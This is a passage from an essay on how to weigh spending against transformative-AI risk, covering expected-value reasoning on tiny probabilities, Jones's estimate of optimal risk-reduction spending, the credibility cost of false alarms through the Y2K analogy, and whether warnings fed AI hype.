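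AI is harder to prepare for because no one knows when it will become transformative, and there is no complete fix for its risks. There may also be no equivalent of Italy to learn from, since a dangerous system built in one country could harm all the others.

### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

The rule seems to allow absurd conclusions. Suppose someone claims that a $1 billion project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a loss of $10 quadrillion. The expected saving is $10 billion, so the project appears to be worth ten times its cost. The same argument could support almost any project, including some forms of cryonics.

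The best reply is that nobody can estimate such a small chance well enough to use it. The project might be as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it, in which case the expected benefit is zero. Both the probability and the claim that the project would help should be based on evidence, such as a trend or a survey.

People usually give much larger probabilities for AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones assumes only 1%. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth about $100,000 per person, more than average annual output per person. In most of the cases he examines, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even without counting benefits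 to future generations. For America, that is over $300 billion a year.

However, the result depends on a guess about how much risk the spending would remove. Jones's main case assumes that half the risk is removable and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If it would remove less than about 15% of the removable part, the optimal spending in his model is zero, even with the 1% risk. His argument shows that a fairly small risk can justify a lot of spending, but not that any particular programme is worth the money.

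### Do false alarms destroy credibility?

TIME describes how Y2K became a punch line soon after people heeded the warnings. If the public treats every unnecessary precaution as a hoax, it may ignore the next warning.

The rule should include this cost. If a false alarm would do $15 billion of damage by making people ignore later warnings, the $10 billion programme that would save $100 billion is worth funding only if 100*p* is greater than 10 + 15(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the loss. This raises the threshold from 10% to about 22%.

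Much of the preparation for transformative AI doesn't require alarming the public. A government can hire people to test AI models without announcing that AGI is coming next year. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, Australia's Treasury advised calm before 2000 and thought the greatest immediate threat from Y2K was a loss of confidence. People who do warn the public can protect their credibility by giving a probability and saying beforehand that the precaution will probably prove unnecessary.

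### Do warnings feed the hype?

Marcus argues that people who warned of imminent AGI wanted to slow AI down, but instead gave AI companies free publicity and helped make them rich. He thinks the warnings may also have persuaded the US government that language models were vital to the nation, and so contributed to its dispute with Anthropic over military use. Meanwhile, more immediate problems such as cybercrime and fake pornography got less attention.

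The warnings could plausibly have contributed to the AI boom. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people, which can help make the forecasts come true. Gordon Moore said something similar about his own prediction for computer chips, which the industry adopted as a target. But Marcus doesn't show how much of the boom the warnings caused. Most of Anthropic's customers are presumably paying for a useful product, whatever they have heard about AGI. The warnings probably mattered more in earlier years, when investors had little revenue to judge by.

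Silence would also do harm, because governments can't prepare for a risk that nobody has told them about. Making warnings more specific helps. "There is a 20% chance of this by 2029, so we should spend $5 billion on testing" is much less useful to a company as advertising than "AGI is imminent", and it gives a government a proposal it can check.
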